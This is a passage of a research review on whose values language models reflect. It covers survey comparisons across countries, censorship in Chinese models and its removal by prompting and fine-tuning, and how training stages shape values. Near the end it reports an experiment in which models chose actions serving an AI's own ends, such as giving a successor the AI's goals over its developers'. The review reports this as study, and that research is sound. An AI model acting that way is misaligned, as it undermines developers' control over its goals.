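These models are older and mostly much smaller than the ones Daryani and colleagues tested, so the scores probably understate what a leading assistant can do now. But different studies find the weakest match in the same places. Jordan was the farthest country from four of the GPT models that Tao and colleagues tested, and the African-Islamic group was among the groups that the occupational prompts barely reached. Within countries, the match is weakest for the people least visible online. *Implicit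 bias in digital health* found that models represented the public health attitudes of internet users better than those of people who are offline, and those of educated, higher-income groups better than those of others.

These rankings cover 59 countries, but only four are in sub-Saharan Africa (Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe), and India is missing. The places with the least text for a model to learn from may also lack the survey data needed to detect the problem.

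### Tracing the gap to a cause

A survey can show that a model's answers differ from a population's, but it can't show which stage of training caused the difference, because it tests only the finished model. Tao and colleagues list three possible causes: the English prompts, the skewed training text and the values of an American development team. They found that GPT-3.5-turbo's answers were much more secular than GPT-3's, and they suggest that RLHF, which was new in GPT-3.5-turbo's training, caused the shift. This is a guess, because OpenAI also changed other things between the two models.

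Durmus and colleagues, by contrast, compared versions of their model with different amounts of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. This doesn't rule out post-training as an influence. North Americans had supplied most of the feedback and most of the pretraining text was in English, so both stages probably pushed the answers in the same direction, and extra feedback may have had little left to change.

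Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training text explains the tilt, partly because of AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic. They could not place AceGPT on the map because it refused to answer the question about national pride. When they filled in a neutral answer for illustration, the model landed nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby. But they asked all the questions in English, and they warn against relying on the invented answer.

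Jian and colleagues also tested versions of Llama 2 that had undergone continued pretraining in one of six languages. Average accuracy rose for all six, but only slightly. For Arabic the average gain was about 1.6%, with results ranging from a loss of 1.2% in Jordan to a gain of 3.4% in Morocco. Preference optimization mostly failed to raise accuracy. The preference data were general-purpose judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of training on judgments collected in Jordan or Morocco.

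Surveys also don't show whether the gap affects ordinary use, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge. Jeripity Venkata (2026) studied advice instead in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, on behalf of users in ten countries. Two other language models rated the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and he compared the ratings with responses from each country to a related WVS question.

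The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85, and on questions about marriage and women's careers. For Japan the gap was reversed, at −0.43, because the models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than the survey shows them to be. This fits the finding that models give outdated portrayals of countries. The advice was slightly more deferential than the survey answers on whether to challenge a manager.

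This is the best sign that the tilt reaches users, but the size of the gap is doubtful. The two judges agreed only moderately (correlation 0.575), and the survey question matched to the arranged-marriage dilemma was about divorce. The gap was also nearly as large for Germany (0.68) as for India (0.82). Either the models are too individualist even for Germans, or a rating of advice can't be compared directly with a survey average. To find out which, researchers would need to ask Germans and Indians for advice on the same dilemmas and rate their replies the same way.

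## Comparisons of American and Chinese models

Chinese companies train large models from scratch, so their models provide the closest thing to a real-world test of domestic pretraining. If domestic pretraining were enough to give a model local values, Chinese models should answer more like Chinese people than American models do. They often do on political questions, especially those about China, but on everyday moral questions the difference between the two groups of models is small and inconsistent.

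### Political judgments

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*. The study has since appeared in the journal npj Artificial Intelligence, according to *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026). They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported, using plain prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, the same model read the description and judged how its writer probably felt about the person, from very negative to very positive. This method resembles ordinary use more than a questionnaire does, but each model graded its own text, so some of the differences may come from the grading.

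Buyl and colleagues tagged the figures with 61 political positions, such as support for or hostility to the European Union, and averaged each model's ratings for each tag in each language. They then applied principal component analysis, the method behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. The first component accounts for 54.7% of the variation and runs from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The second accounts for 11.3% and runs from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world.

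Each point on the map is one model answering in one language, and both the model and the language affect its position, so neither percentage measures the size of an origin effect or a language effect. Prompts in English, French and Spanish moved answers toward the progressive end, while prompts in Arabic, Chinese and Russian moved them the other way. Averages by region showed a similar divide, with Western models relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights and minority groups, and Russian models to those associated with Russia and traditional morality.

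American models prompted in English were more favorable toward Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models prompted in Chinese were more favorable toward Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because both the model's origin and the prompt language differed, this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

Bladon and Bent (2026) also report English-only results in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They gave models short accounts of a clash between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and the order of the names to cancel out other preferences. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. The other three Chinese assistants, Baichuan 2, GLM 4 and Yi 1.5, were near neutral or mildly against China,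 and the three Western assistants leaned against it.

A model's Chinese origin was therefore a poor predictor of whether it took China's side. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the scenarios did not cover Taiwan, Tiananmen or Xinjiang, the subjects on which Chinese developers have the most reason to control the answers.

### Everyday values

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru et al., 2026) compared two American and two Chinese models on broader social questions. It used 281 statements selected from about 1,500 debates on Kialo, a public debating site. Each statement related to at least one of the six scales that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede devised to compare national cultures. For example, agreeing that "Unpaid internships should be banned" counts as rejecting unequal power.

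Negru and colleagues conclude that the models reflect the values of the countries where they were developed. But their main comparison uses only the statements on which the American and Chinese groups disagreed, which makes the groups look more different than they are. The scores for all the relevant statements, on a scale from −2 to +2 and with each model answering in its home language, show a different pattern.

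| Hofstede scale | GPT-4.1 (US) | Llama 3 (US) | DeepSeek-R1 (China) | Qwen 2.5 (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of unequal power | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Achievement and fixed gender roles | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| Avoidance of uncertainty | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
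| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

On every scale, the two American models' scores differ more from each other than the American average differs from the Chinese average. DeepSeek scores closest to Llama on five of the six scales, and Qwen scores closest to GPT-4.1 on four. Switching between English and Chinese prompts mostly made no statistically significant difference, though it did on two scales for GPT-4.1 and two for DeepSeek.

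The scales are also rough. They rely on models from the same four families to interpret what agreement with each statement means. When four people checked a sample, their scores differed by more than a point, on average, on three of the six scales. Still, the overlap between the two groups fits the cultural map results, in which Nguyen and Ahmad found Chinese models in the same self-expression half as Western ones. Models trained from scratch in China have not reliably given recognisably Chinese answers to moral questions, though their developers may not have been aiming for that.

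### Knowledge of Chinese culture

Chinese models have a clearer advantage in cultural knowledge. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six Chinese and four American models on 629 questions about traditional culture, including history, poetry and opera, with web search switched off. The Chinese models led by 6.5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 10.7 on fill-in-the-blank questions and 16.4 on short-answer questions.

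Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 got every multiple-choice and fill-in question right, along with 24 of the 29 short answers. GPT-5.1 got only six short answers right. When asked for poems about the winter solstice, for example, it gave one about the Cold Food Festival, which falls in spring. The American models were much better at recognising answers than producing them, and all scored about 90% or more on the multiple-choice questions.

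The questions came from a public GitHub collection that cites a Chinese college's 2018 quiz. Some models may therefore have been trained on the questions and answers, and Chinese developers seem more likely to have collected them. Chinese training didn't guarantee a right answer. Half of the ten models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ant Group's Lingguang, failed to identify a historical figure from a line comparing him with two famous Han dynasty generals.

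Country of origin seems to matter much less for obscure subjects. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) tested three American models and DeepSeek-V3 on ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. One question was whether Adlam, a script that two Guinean teenagers invented in the 1980s, runs from right to left. The models tended to make the same kinds of mistakes. The correlation between error patterns ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 across all pairs, and all four models gave the same wrong answer on 172 of the 3,000 questions.

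Fukui attributes this to text that all four developers used for training. That is plausible, but the answer key is Fukui's own database, and a mistake in it would look like an error shared by every model. Almost half of the shared errors concerned whether a script was used for religion, which is less clear-cut than the direction of writing. Excluding those questions lowered the average correlation only to 0.87. If shared text is the cause, a national developer that fills its corpus with the same web pages will reproduce many of the same errors.

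### Political restrictions in Chinese models

Political refusals should be considered separately because Chinese companies must restrict what their models say, whatever their staff or customers believe. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of the state. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* describes these rules as a legal mandate to build Communist Party censorship into models. Companies must also register a service before its public launch, and 611 services had registered by November 2025, according to *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies.

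Pan and Xu's peer-reviewed study, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, compared Chinese models with others on 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused much more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers. CEIAS reports refusal rates of 30% to 60% for Chinese models and 0% to 3% for the others. It adds that when Chinese models did answer, they sometimes disputed the premise, left out key information or made up facts. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so Pan and Xu argue that weaker technology or a different market can't fully explain the gap.

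Chinese models' refusals also seem to reflect the state's concerns more than the public's values. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that these models refuse most often when a request could help people organise. This was true even of lawful, nonviolent activity in support of the government, which many of its Chinese supporters would presumably find unobjectionable. The models also refused 42% of anti-government requests with little potential for collective action. They probably did not mistake these requests for attempts to mobilise people, since three of the models correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time when asked only to classify it.

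The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, according to NIST's September 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The underlying rates were fairly low. On one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 aligned with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

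CAISI's later test of Kimi K2 Thinking found a bigger difference between languages. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model aligned with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its question set by then, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones for DeepSeek. The most recent CAISI evaluation cited here, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026), covers capability and cost but gives no censorship score.

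The American government has an interest in these findings. Its AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the DeepSeek report shows why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The academic studies reached similar findings, so there is little doubt that the restrictions exist. CAISI's choice of narratives and its judgment of which are misleading deserve more caution.

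Refusals about China can also come from a general reluctance to discuss politics. To separate this from reluctance specific to China, *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often 19 models complied with requests based on ordinary political claims and on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China. For ten models, compliance dropped by less than 10 points on the claims critical of China. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with those claims (83%) than with the ordinary ones (70%), which suggests general caution rather than protection of Beijing. For the two Chinese developers tested, the paper attributes part of their models' reluctance to political censorship.

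### Whether the restrictions can be removed

A company can restrict a model by putting a filter around it or by training the model to refuse. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, a 2025 study of political figures, helps to distinguish these methods by sorting refusals into error messages, canned replies and refusals that the model writes itself. Error messages and canned replies suggest a filter in the hosted service. When Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked three Chinese chatbots about the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo, none gave any information. RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI* quotes the reply "Let's change the subject."

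Downloading an open-weight model removes the hosted service's filter but not any refusals the model learned in training. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 by generating questions about sensitive topics and having another model classify the answers as censored or not. According to CEIAS's summary of the study, the restrictions remained when the model ran locally. Running a Chinese model on domestic hardware therefore does not remove all of its censorship.

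Further training can remove much of the censorship in Chinese models. The American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that fine-tuning for honesty was among the most effective of several methods for getting truthful answers from censored Chinese models.

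Two methods that needed no training also worked well on DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5. One gives the model a passage to continue instead of a question to answer, and the other shows it a few example answers first. Since neither method changes the parameters, the models must already have contained much of the information they withheld. In these cases, pretraining in China had not kept the forbidden facts out of the models, and later training had only made the models less likely to state them.

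Slanted answers may be harder to correct than refusals. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen 2.5 to answer as neutrally as possible, its preference for China on their main question fell from odds of about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1, which is still strong. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF) found that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove what the Chinese Communist Party calls guidance of public opinion. MPF's *Guided Intelligence* distinguishes this shaping of content from simple censorship. The agency exists to counter foreign influence, so it too has an interest in the result, but its finding is plausible because a one-sided summary looks like any other answer and is therefore harder to spot and train against than a refusal.

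Some versions of SEA-LION are built on Qwen, and any regional model built on Qwen or DeepSeek could inherit both problems. MPF's tests suggest that the risk is real, although they don't show how much any particular regional model inherits. Local fine-tuning on family advice or cooking is unlikely to change a model's account of Tiananmen. Testing only in the local language might also miss the problem, since Kimi K2 Thinking showed little censorship in Spanish and Arabic but a lot in Chinese. A careful developer would therefore also test sensitive subjects in Chinese, and check the content of the answers as well as the refusal rate.

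### What country of origin combines

Chinese and American models differ in their training text, in the people who write and judge example answers, in the law that applies to their developers and in company policy, so a comparison by country varies all of these at once. Buyl and colleagues say they could not identify the causes of the differences they found, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models. Negru and colleagues think post-training is a more plausible source than pretraining, but their experiment doesn't test this.

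Differences between models from the same country show that company policy, or something else specific to each developer, also matters. Buyl and colleagues found Google's Gemini much more favourable to progressive figures than xAI's Grok. Among Chinese models prompted in Chinese, Baidu's leaned more toward China and Russia, and Alibaba's more toward the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu designs its model for the domestic market while Alibaba wants international users, which would explain why two companies subject to the same law produced models with different political leanings.

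Models also learn from text published in other countries. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, according to research on Chinese state media described by Osmonbekov (2026) in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship bias in every model it evaluated. An American developer has no duty to follow Chinese content rules, but its models can absorb the effects of those rules from text published under them. Likewise, if a government pretrains a national model on its own country's censored press, the model will learn from what the censors allowed, even if nobody later trains it to refuse a question.

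## Following a model's values through its training stages

To find out which stage of training gave a model its values, researchers use checkpoints, which are copies of a model's parameters saved at intervals during training. They put the same questions to checkpoints from before, during and after each stage, and attribute any change in the answers to the training in between. They need either published checkpoints or the means to do the training themselves.

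### Fine-tuning and the default answer

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four base models themselves, putting each through SFT and then preference optimization. Two of the models were from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers took 550 questions that call for a judgment, such as whether to stop immigration, from PRISM, a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries. The questions cover 11 topics, with 50 on each.

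At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over the topic's 50 questions. When two of them checked 100 classifications by hand, they agreed with 92%. They summarised the changes with two measures:

- **Drift magnitude** is the average probability of a stance at the end of a stage minus its probability at the start. If support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift magnitude is 0.15.
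- **Drift time** is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before the stance comes close to its highest or lowest level.

SFT changed the answers early and often substantially. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised neutrality by only 0.01 and support for immigration by 0.15.

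The difference comes from the example answers. Bhatia and colleagues classified the examples in each dataset that resembled their questions, and found that 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. People use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions. Nobody designed either to teach a position on immigration, but the models learned the positions too. A domestically pretrained model could also pick up an American assistant's habits from the example answers used to train it.

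Base models don't reliably answer questions, so Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" after each question. Some of the early change may still reflect a model learning to answer at all, but that can't explain why the two datasets pushed the same model in different directions. A model's stance on an issue is also not the same as a culture. Chatbots are habitually neutral on immigration, for example, and that neutrality doesn't place a model closer to Jordan or to Finland.

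### What preference data changes

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on two popular preference datasets, using three methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, penalizes the model for moving away from its SFT version. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without fitting a separate scoring model, but still compares the model with its SFT version. SimPO drops that comparison and stops widening the gap between the two answers' probabilities once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin.

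They conclude that this stage caused little or no change in values, though "little" is fairer than "none". On abortion, no stance moved by more than 0.13, but on climate change, SimPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20. Both increases are larger than the 0.15 that they count as a real shift when it comes from Alpaca.

The preference data could explain the small effects, because the two answers in a pair usually take the same position and differ in length, tone or style. If both answers favour cutting emissions and a judge picks the clearer one, the model learns to prefer clarity but doesn't learn which position to take on emissions.

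To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset the supportive answer was always the preferred one, and in the other version it was always the rejected one. The results for the small Llama model on immigration depended heavily on the method:

- With DPO, preferring supportive answers raised support by 0.53. Preferring opposing answers moved the model only partway, and opposition did not become its main stance.
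- With SimPO, preferring supportive answers raised support by 0.15.
- With PPO, support changed by 0.00 in one version and −0.02 in the other. Weakening the penalty allowed larger changes.

A national team that relies on preference judgments therefore needs pairs of answers that differ on the value in question and a training method that lets the model's position change. Even then, the team may find it easier to strengthen a position the model already takes than to reverse one, so it would do better to get the SFT answers right first.

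Evidence from Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released its training data and the checkpoint from each stage, suggests a larger role for the preference stage. Sun, Conmy and Engels followed the model through its training in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* and describe their test in a longer account, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*. The test uses 43,960 requests, each of which forces an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as "luxury" and "trauma responsiveness". A language model judged how strongly each answer favoured each value, and the researchers converted the results into a ranking, much as wins and losses are converted into chess ratings.

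The largest changes came during SFT and DPO. Values related to safety rose in SFT, which included examples written to teach safety, and fell again in DPO. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed the model's values little, perhaps because it rewarded answers that a program could check and used no further preference judgments.

However, most of the change during DPO came from Olmo refusing fewer requests. A refusal was the highest-scoring answer for many of the values, so a model that refuses less scores lower on all of them at once. Sun and colleagues could predict the order of the changes quite well from the DPO data alone, without training anything (a rank correlation of 0.741), but they think their method mainly detected the fall in refusals. The same problem could affect cultural tests. A model that stops declining questions about abortion may seem to have new values when it has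 only become more willing to answer.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* also describes a case in which preference training made a model less safe. Sun and colleagues trained Olmo on pairs in which the preferred answer was the safer one, but even the preferred answers were less safe than what Olmo would have written by itself. A country could likewise make a good model worse by training it on judgments between two poor answers.

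Deliberate training can move a model toward a chosen value. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took base models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 families and trained a separate copy for each value. The values came from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. Training used either 4,000 preference pairs per value or SFT examples built from 5,000 prompts, and the copies consistently moved toward their target values. A ministry or university could afford to commission datasets this small.

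The training also changed how the models handled values it had not targeted. Predictions of these changes based on written descriptions of the values barely correlated with the actual effects (0.05), while predictions based on the model's internal activity did better (0.45). A team that trained a model to show more deference to parents would therefore have to test it broadly afterwards for side effects.

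### Where disagreement disappears

Ziaei's study of simulated survey respondents follows a different property through training, namely how much the simulated people disagree. It starts with the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and continues with Tulu 3, a series of models made from that base, with checkpoints published after SFT, after DPO and after a last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each version predicted 10,000 real answers that people in 12 countries gave to six World Values Survey questions.

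The table shows how often the predictions were right and their dispersion retention, where 1 means that their spread matches the real spread. The Western countries are Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. The others are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

| Version | Correct answers | Retention, all countries | Retention, Western | Retention, other |
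|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After SFT | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| DPO version, fine-tuned on survey data | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

SFT removed about half of the spread and raised accuracy by only 0.9 points. It also created a gap between the two groups of countries that was absent in the base model and remained after the later stages.

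Some of the base model's wide spread was probably noise, so it doesn't prove that the model represented each population accurately. Its simulated people disagreed more than real people do, and its average error was larger than the SFT version's (1.12 points on the answer scale against 0.93). But Ziaei also measured how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn the simulated distribution into the real one. That distance was 0.52 for the base model, the lowest of any model in the study, and 0.71 for the SFT version. SFT therefore removed some real disagreement along with the noise.

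Ziaei then fine-tuned the DPO version on 100,000 survey answers to 15 other questions. This produced the accurate but uniform model described earlier. It kept only 11% of the real spread in answers for Nigeria, 16% for Ethiopia, 25% for Kenya and 60% for China, compared with 70% to 87% for the five Western countries.

This is partly because a model guessing one person's answer from a short description does best, on average, by giving the typical answer for similar people, and typical answers vary less than real ones. Ziaei calculates that an ideal guesser with the same descriptions would keep about 31% of the spread. The results for Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria fall below that, so the model also missed differences it could have predicted from the descriptions.

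When asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the fine-tuned model answered 1, "never justifiable", for all 1,544 people it simulated. GPT-4o, which Ziaei had not fine-tuned, also answered 1 for everyone. The real average in Kenya was 3.44 out of 10. Few governments would want an assistant to defend wife-beating, so the answer is acceptable as a default, but it is a badly wrong prediction of public opinion. A health ministry that relied on it would wrongly conclude that Kenya didn't need a campaign against domestic violence.

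Ziaei tried several ways of restoring the spread:

- Making the model's choice of words more random changed only 3.7% of its predictions and left the spread almost the same.
- Rewarding a smaller Qwen model according to how common each answer was among real respondents made things worse, cutting its retention from 0.73 to 0.21. The surest way to earn that reward is to give the most common answer every time.
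- Sending 5% of the questions to a Qwen model without survey fine-tuning raised retention from 0.51 to 0.62 on a held-out part of the data, but Nigeria reached only 0.36.
- Asking GPT-4o to state how a population's answers would be distributed, and then drawing from that distribution, restored the spread on the question about wife-beating. Accuracy fell by 12 points.

The GPT-4o result is the most useful for locating the cause. Post-training had made the model give the same answer for everybody, but it could still describe a population whose members disagreed. At least in this case, post-training had suppressed the variety of views in the model's answers without removing its knowledge of them.

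Six questions, all asked in English, are a narrow basis for claims about whole countries. The base model received its instructions as text to continue, while the others received theirs as a chat, which may explain some of the difference between the models. The study also tests a model's knowledge of other people's opinions more than its own values.

The loss of spread also varies with the post-training method. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, made from the same base model as Tulu 3, kept 71% of the spread at about the same accuracy. In the smaller Qwen models, the gap between Western and other countries was slight at every stage tested. A national team that starts from a foreign base model can therefore lose more or less of the spread depending on how it does the post-training.

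### Base models and their assistants compared

Most developers don't publish intermediate checkpoints, but many release both a base model and the assistant made from it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared such pairs as part of a study of 106 models. They asked each model 242 questions from the World Values Survey in 625 imagined situations, which differed in factors such as economic pressure and social rank. They converted the answers into scores on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include tradition, security and self-direction.

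In the pairs Zhang and colleagues illustrate, post-training made a model's answers more concentrated. This fits Ziaei's finding, although the spread here is across situations rather than simulated people. Post-training also moved the models' average position, in directions that differed between model families. Zhang and colleagues say that it moved Qwen models almost directly toward the human average, but of the 18 Qwen pairs they list, nine moved closer and nine moved away. Among six Llama pairs, two moved closer and four moved away. General-purpose post-training therefore reliably changes a model's values but doesn't reliably make them more like those of people.

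These distances come from a two-dimensional projection that can distort them, and the conversion into Schwartz's values is questionable in places. For example, five language models classified each survey question by the values it measures, and all five linked the question about the importance of friends to stimulation (excitement and novelty) and to conformity.

One result seems to support domestic pretraining. Zhang and colleagues tried to shift ten values in each of two assistants by changing the prompt, having the model reason first, or training it further with SFT or DPO. In 19 of the 20 cases, at least one method produced a shift they considered large enough. The exception was tradition in Qwen2.5-7B, which they label "pre-train locked". Tradition is among the values that matter most to governments with cultural concerns.

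The label is stronger than the evidence, which shows only that the less compute-intensive methods fell narrowly short. SFT moved the score by 0.227, while a shift of 0.263 was enough to count for another value. In the other assistant, a Llama model, SFT moved the tradition score by 0.551. Both assistants had been through their developers' post-training before the experiment, so the resistance could have come from that stage rather than from pretraining.

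### Moral distinctions in base models

A base model is still not necessarily morally blank before SFT. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of seven base models and the seven assistants made from them, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They used moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgments draw on the distinct concerns of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

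For each concern, they gave a model about 200 short scenarios and recorded its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. For sanctity, for example, they subtracted the average activations for contrasting scenarios from the average for sanctity scenarios, which gave a direction that represents sanctity inside the model. They then checked the directions against Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. If the model distinguishes sanctity from mere bad manners, posts about sanctity should lie farther along the sanctity direction than the comparison posts.

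The distinctions appeared for all five concerns in all seven base models. Next-word prediction on ordinary text had been enough to produce them, without anyone writing example answers about right and wrong. Some were faint, though. A result only had to score above 0.55 to count, where 0.5 is chance.

Post-training changed the models' existing distinctions among the five concerns unevenly. It strengthened the distinction for care in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity in Mistral 7B, weakened it for all five in Qwen2.5 7B, and barely changed it in Llama 3.1 70B.

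Yu and colleagues also added the directions to the models' activations while the models answered a moral questionnaire. Adding the direction for authority made answers more favourable to authority, and subtracting it made them less so. This worked in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern. The Llama and Mistral assistants responded more strongly than their base models, while the Qwen assistants responded between a quarter and half as strongly as theirs. In each case the concept was present before post-training, and post-training changed how much it affected the answers.

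Liu and colleagues found that different base models also organise values in similar ways. They measured which values lay close together inside each model and compared the patterns across the American Olmo 3 and the Chinese Qwen 3, finding an average correlation of 0.84. If that holds more widely, American and Chinese base models would give a country a similar starting point, at least for broad values. However, the values tested came from an American company's document, so the test provides little evidence about ideas that the document leaves out.

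### Range and default

These findings are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Bhatia and colleagues measured which position a model takes when asked a question, and SFT largely determined that position. Yu and colleagues measured which moral distinctions a model can draw, and it could already draw them before SFT. A base model can continue a letter from a father who forbids his daughter's marriage or from one who blesses it, because its training data includes both kinds. When a user asks an assistant what the father should do, the assistant has to give one answer, and post-training strongly influences which one it gives.

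On this account, a model learns a range of positions in pretraining, and post-training determines which one it expresses by default. This explains why the same Llama model could become neutral or supportive depending on the example answers it was given, why the range of simulated opinions narrowed at the first stage of post-training, and why GPT-4o could still describe disagreement that it didn't normally show.

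The part about selection has direct support, because researchers got different answers when they changed the post-training data but kept the same base model. That evidence comes mostly from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. For larger models, Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post in which Engels and others report that SFT also drives the safety behavior of Google's Gemini.

The part about range is mostly inference. The evidence covers five broad moral concerns, tested on English-language Reddit posts, rather than the more specific judgments that distinguish one country from another. A base model may recognise loyalty in general but have read too little to know how a Jordanian family would weigh a cousin's request for a job against fairness to other applicants. Selecting from the positions a model has learned can't supply one it lacks. Ziaei suspects that Nigeria and Ethiopia lost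 so much of their spread because the pretraining data covered them thinly, but did not measure that coverage. If so, the loss appeared during post-training, but gaps in the pretraining data determined which countries it affected most.

The studies also can't show that pretraining has little influence on the default, a question Bhatia and colleagues explicitly leave aside. They compared base models from two developers, but large web corpora overlap considerably. Similar behavior in the two families could therefore mean either that the corpus doesn't matter or that both developers used much the same one. A model pretrained mostly on Arabic sermons and newspapers might respond differently to the same SFT examples. Testing this requires changing the pretraining text while keeping the later stages the same.

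## Experiments that change the pretraining data

The closest such test comes from AI safety research. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models on text that differed only in how much it discussed AI and how it portrayed AI, then gave all four the same post-training. The experiment bears on the premise behind the case for domestic pretraining, that a disposition learned from the corpus survives later training, although it did not study culture.

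### Changing how the corpus portrays AI

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of English web text, followed by 50 billion tokens that included higher-quality text and multiple-choice questions. One model trained on this text unchanged. For another, the researchers removed most documents about AI, along with those that portrayed other non-human minds as evil. This took out about 9% of the web text, which they replaced with more of the remaining text.

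For the remaining two versions, the researchers added documents written by language models in the style of news articles, research papers, science fiction and so on. These made up about 1% of the text. The AI systems in the added documents behaved well in one version and badly in the other.

Each test question described a situation that an AI assistant might face and offered two possible actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can give it either the developers' goals or the assistant's own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions but not the other 1,503, so the second group shows whether the effect carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action, meaning the one that served the AI's own ends.

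| Pretraining text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing the existing discussion. If the same holds for culture, a government would gain more by adding text in which local people work through local dilemmas than by keeping foreign text out. According to Spliethöver and colleagues, DeepSeek filtered material reflecting US-specific views out of the training data for DeepSeek-V2, a 2024 model, which then did worse on US-focused tests. So excluding text probably has some effect, but a lower score on American tests doesn't mean that the model became more Chinese.

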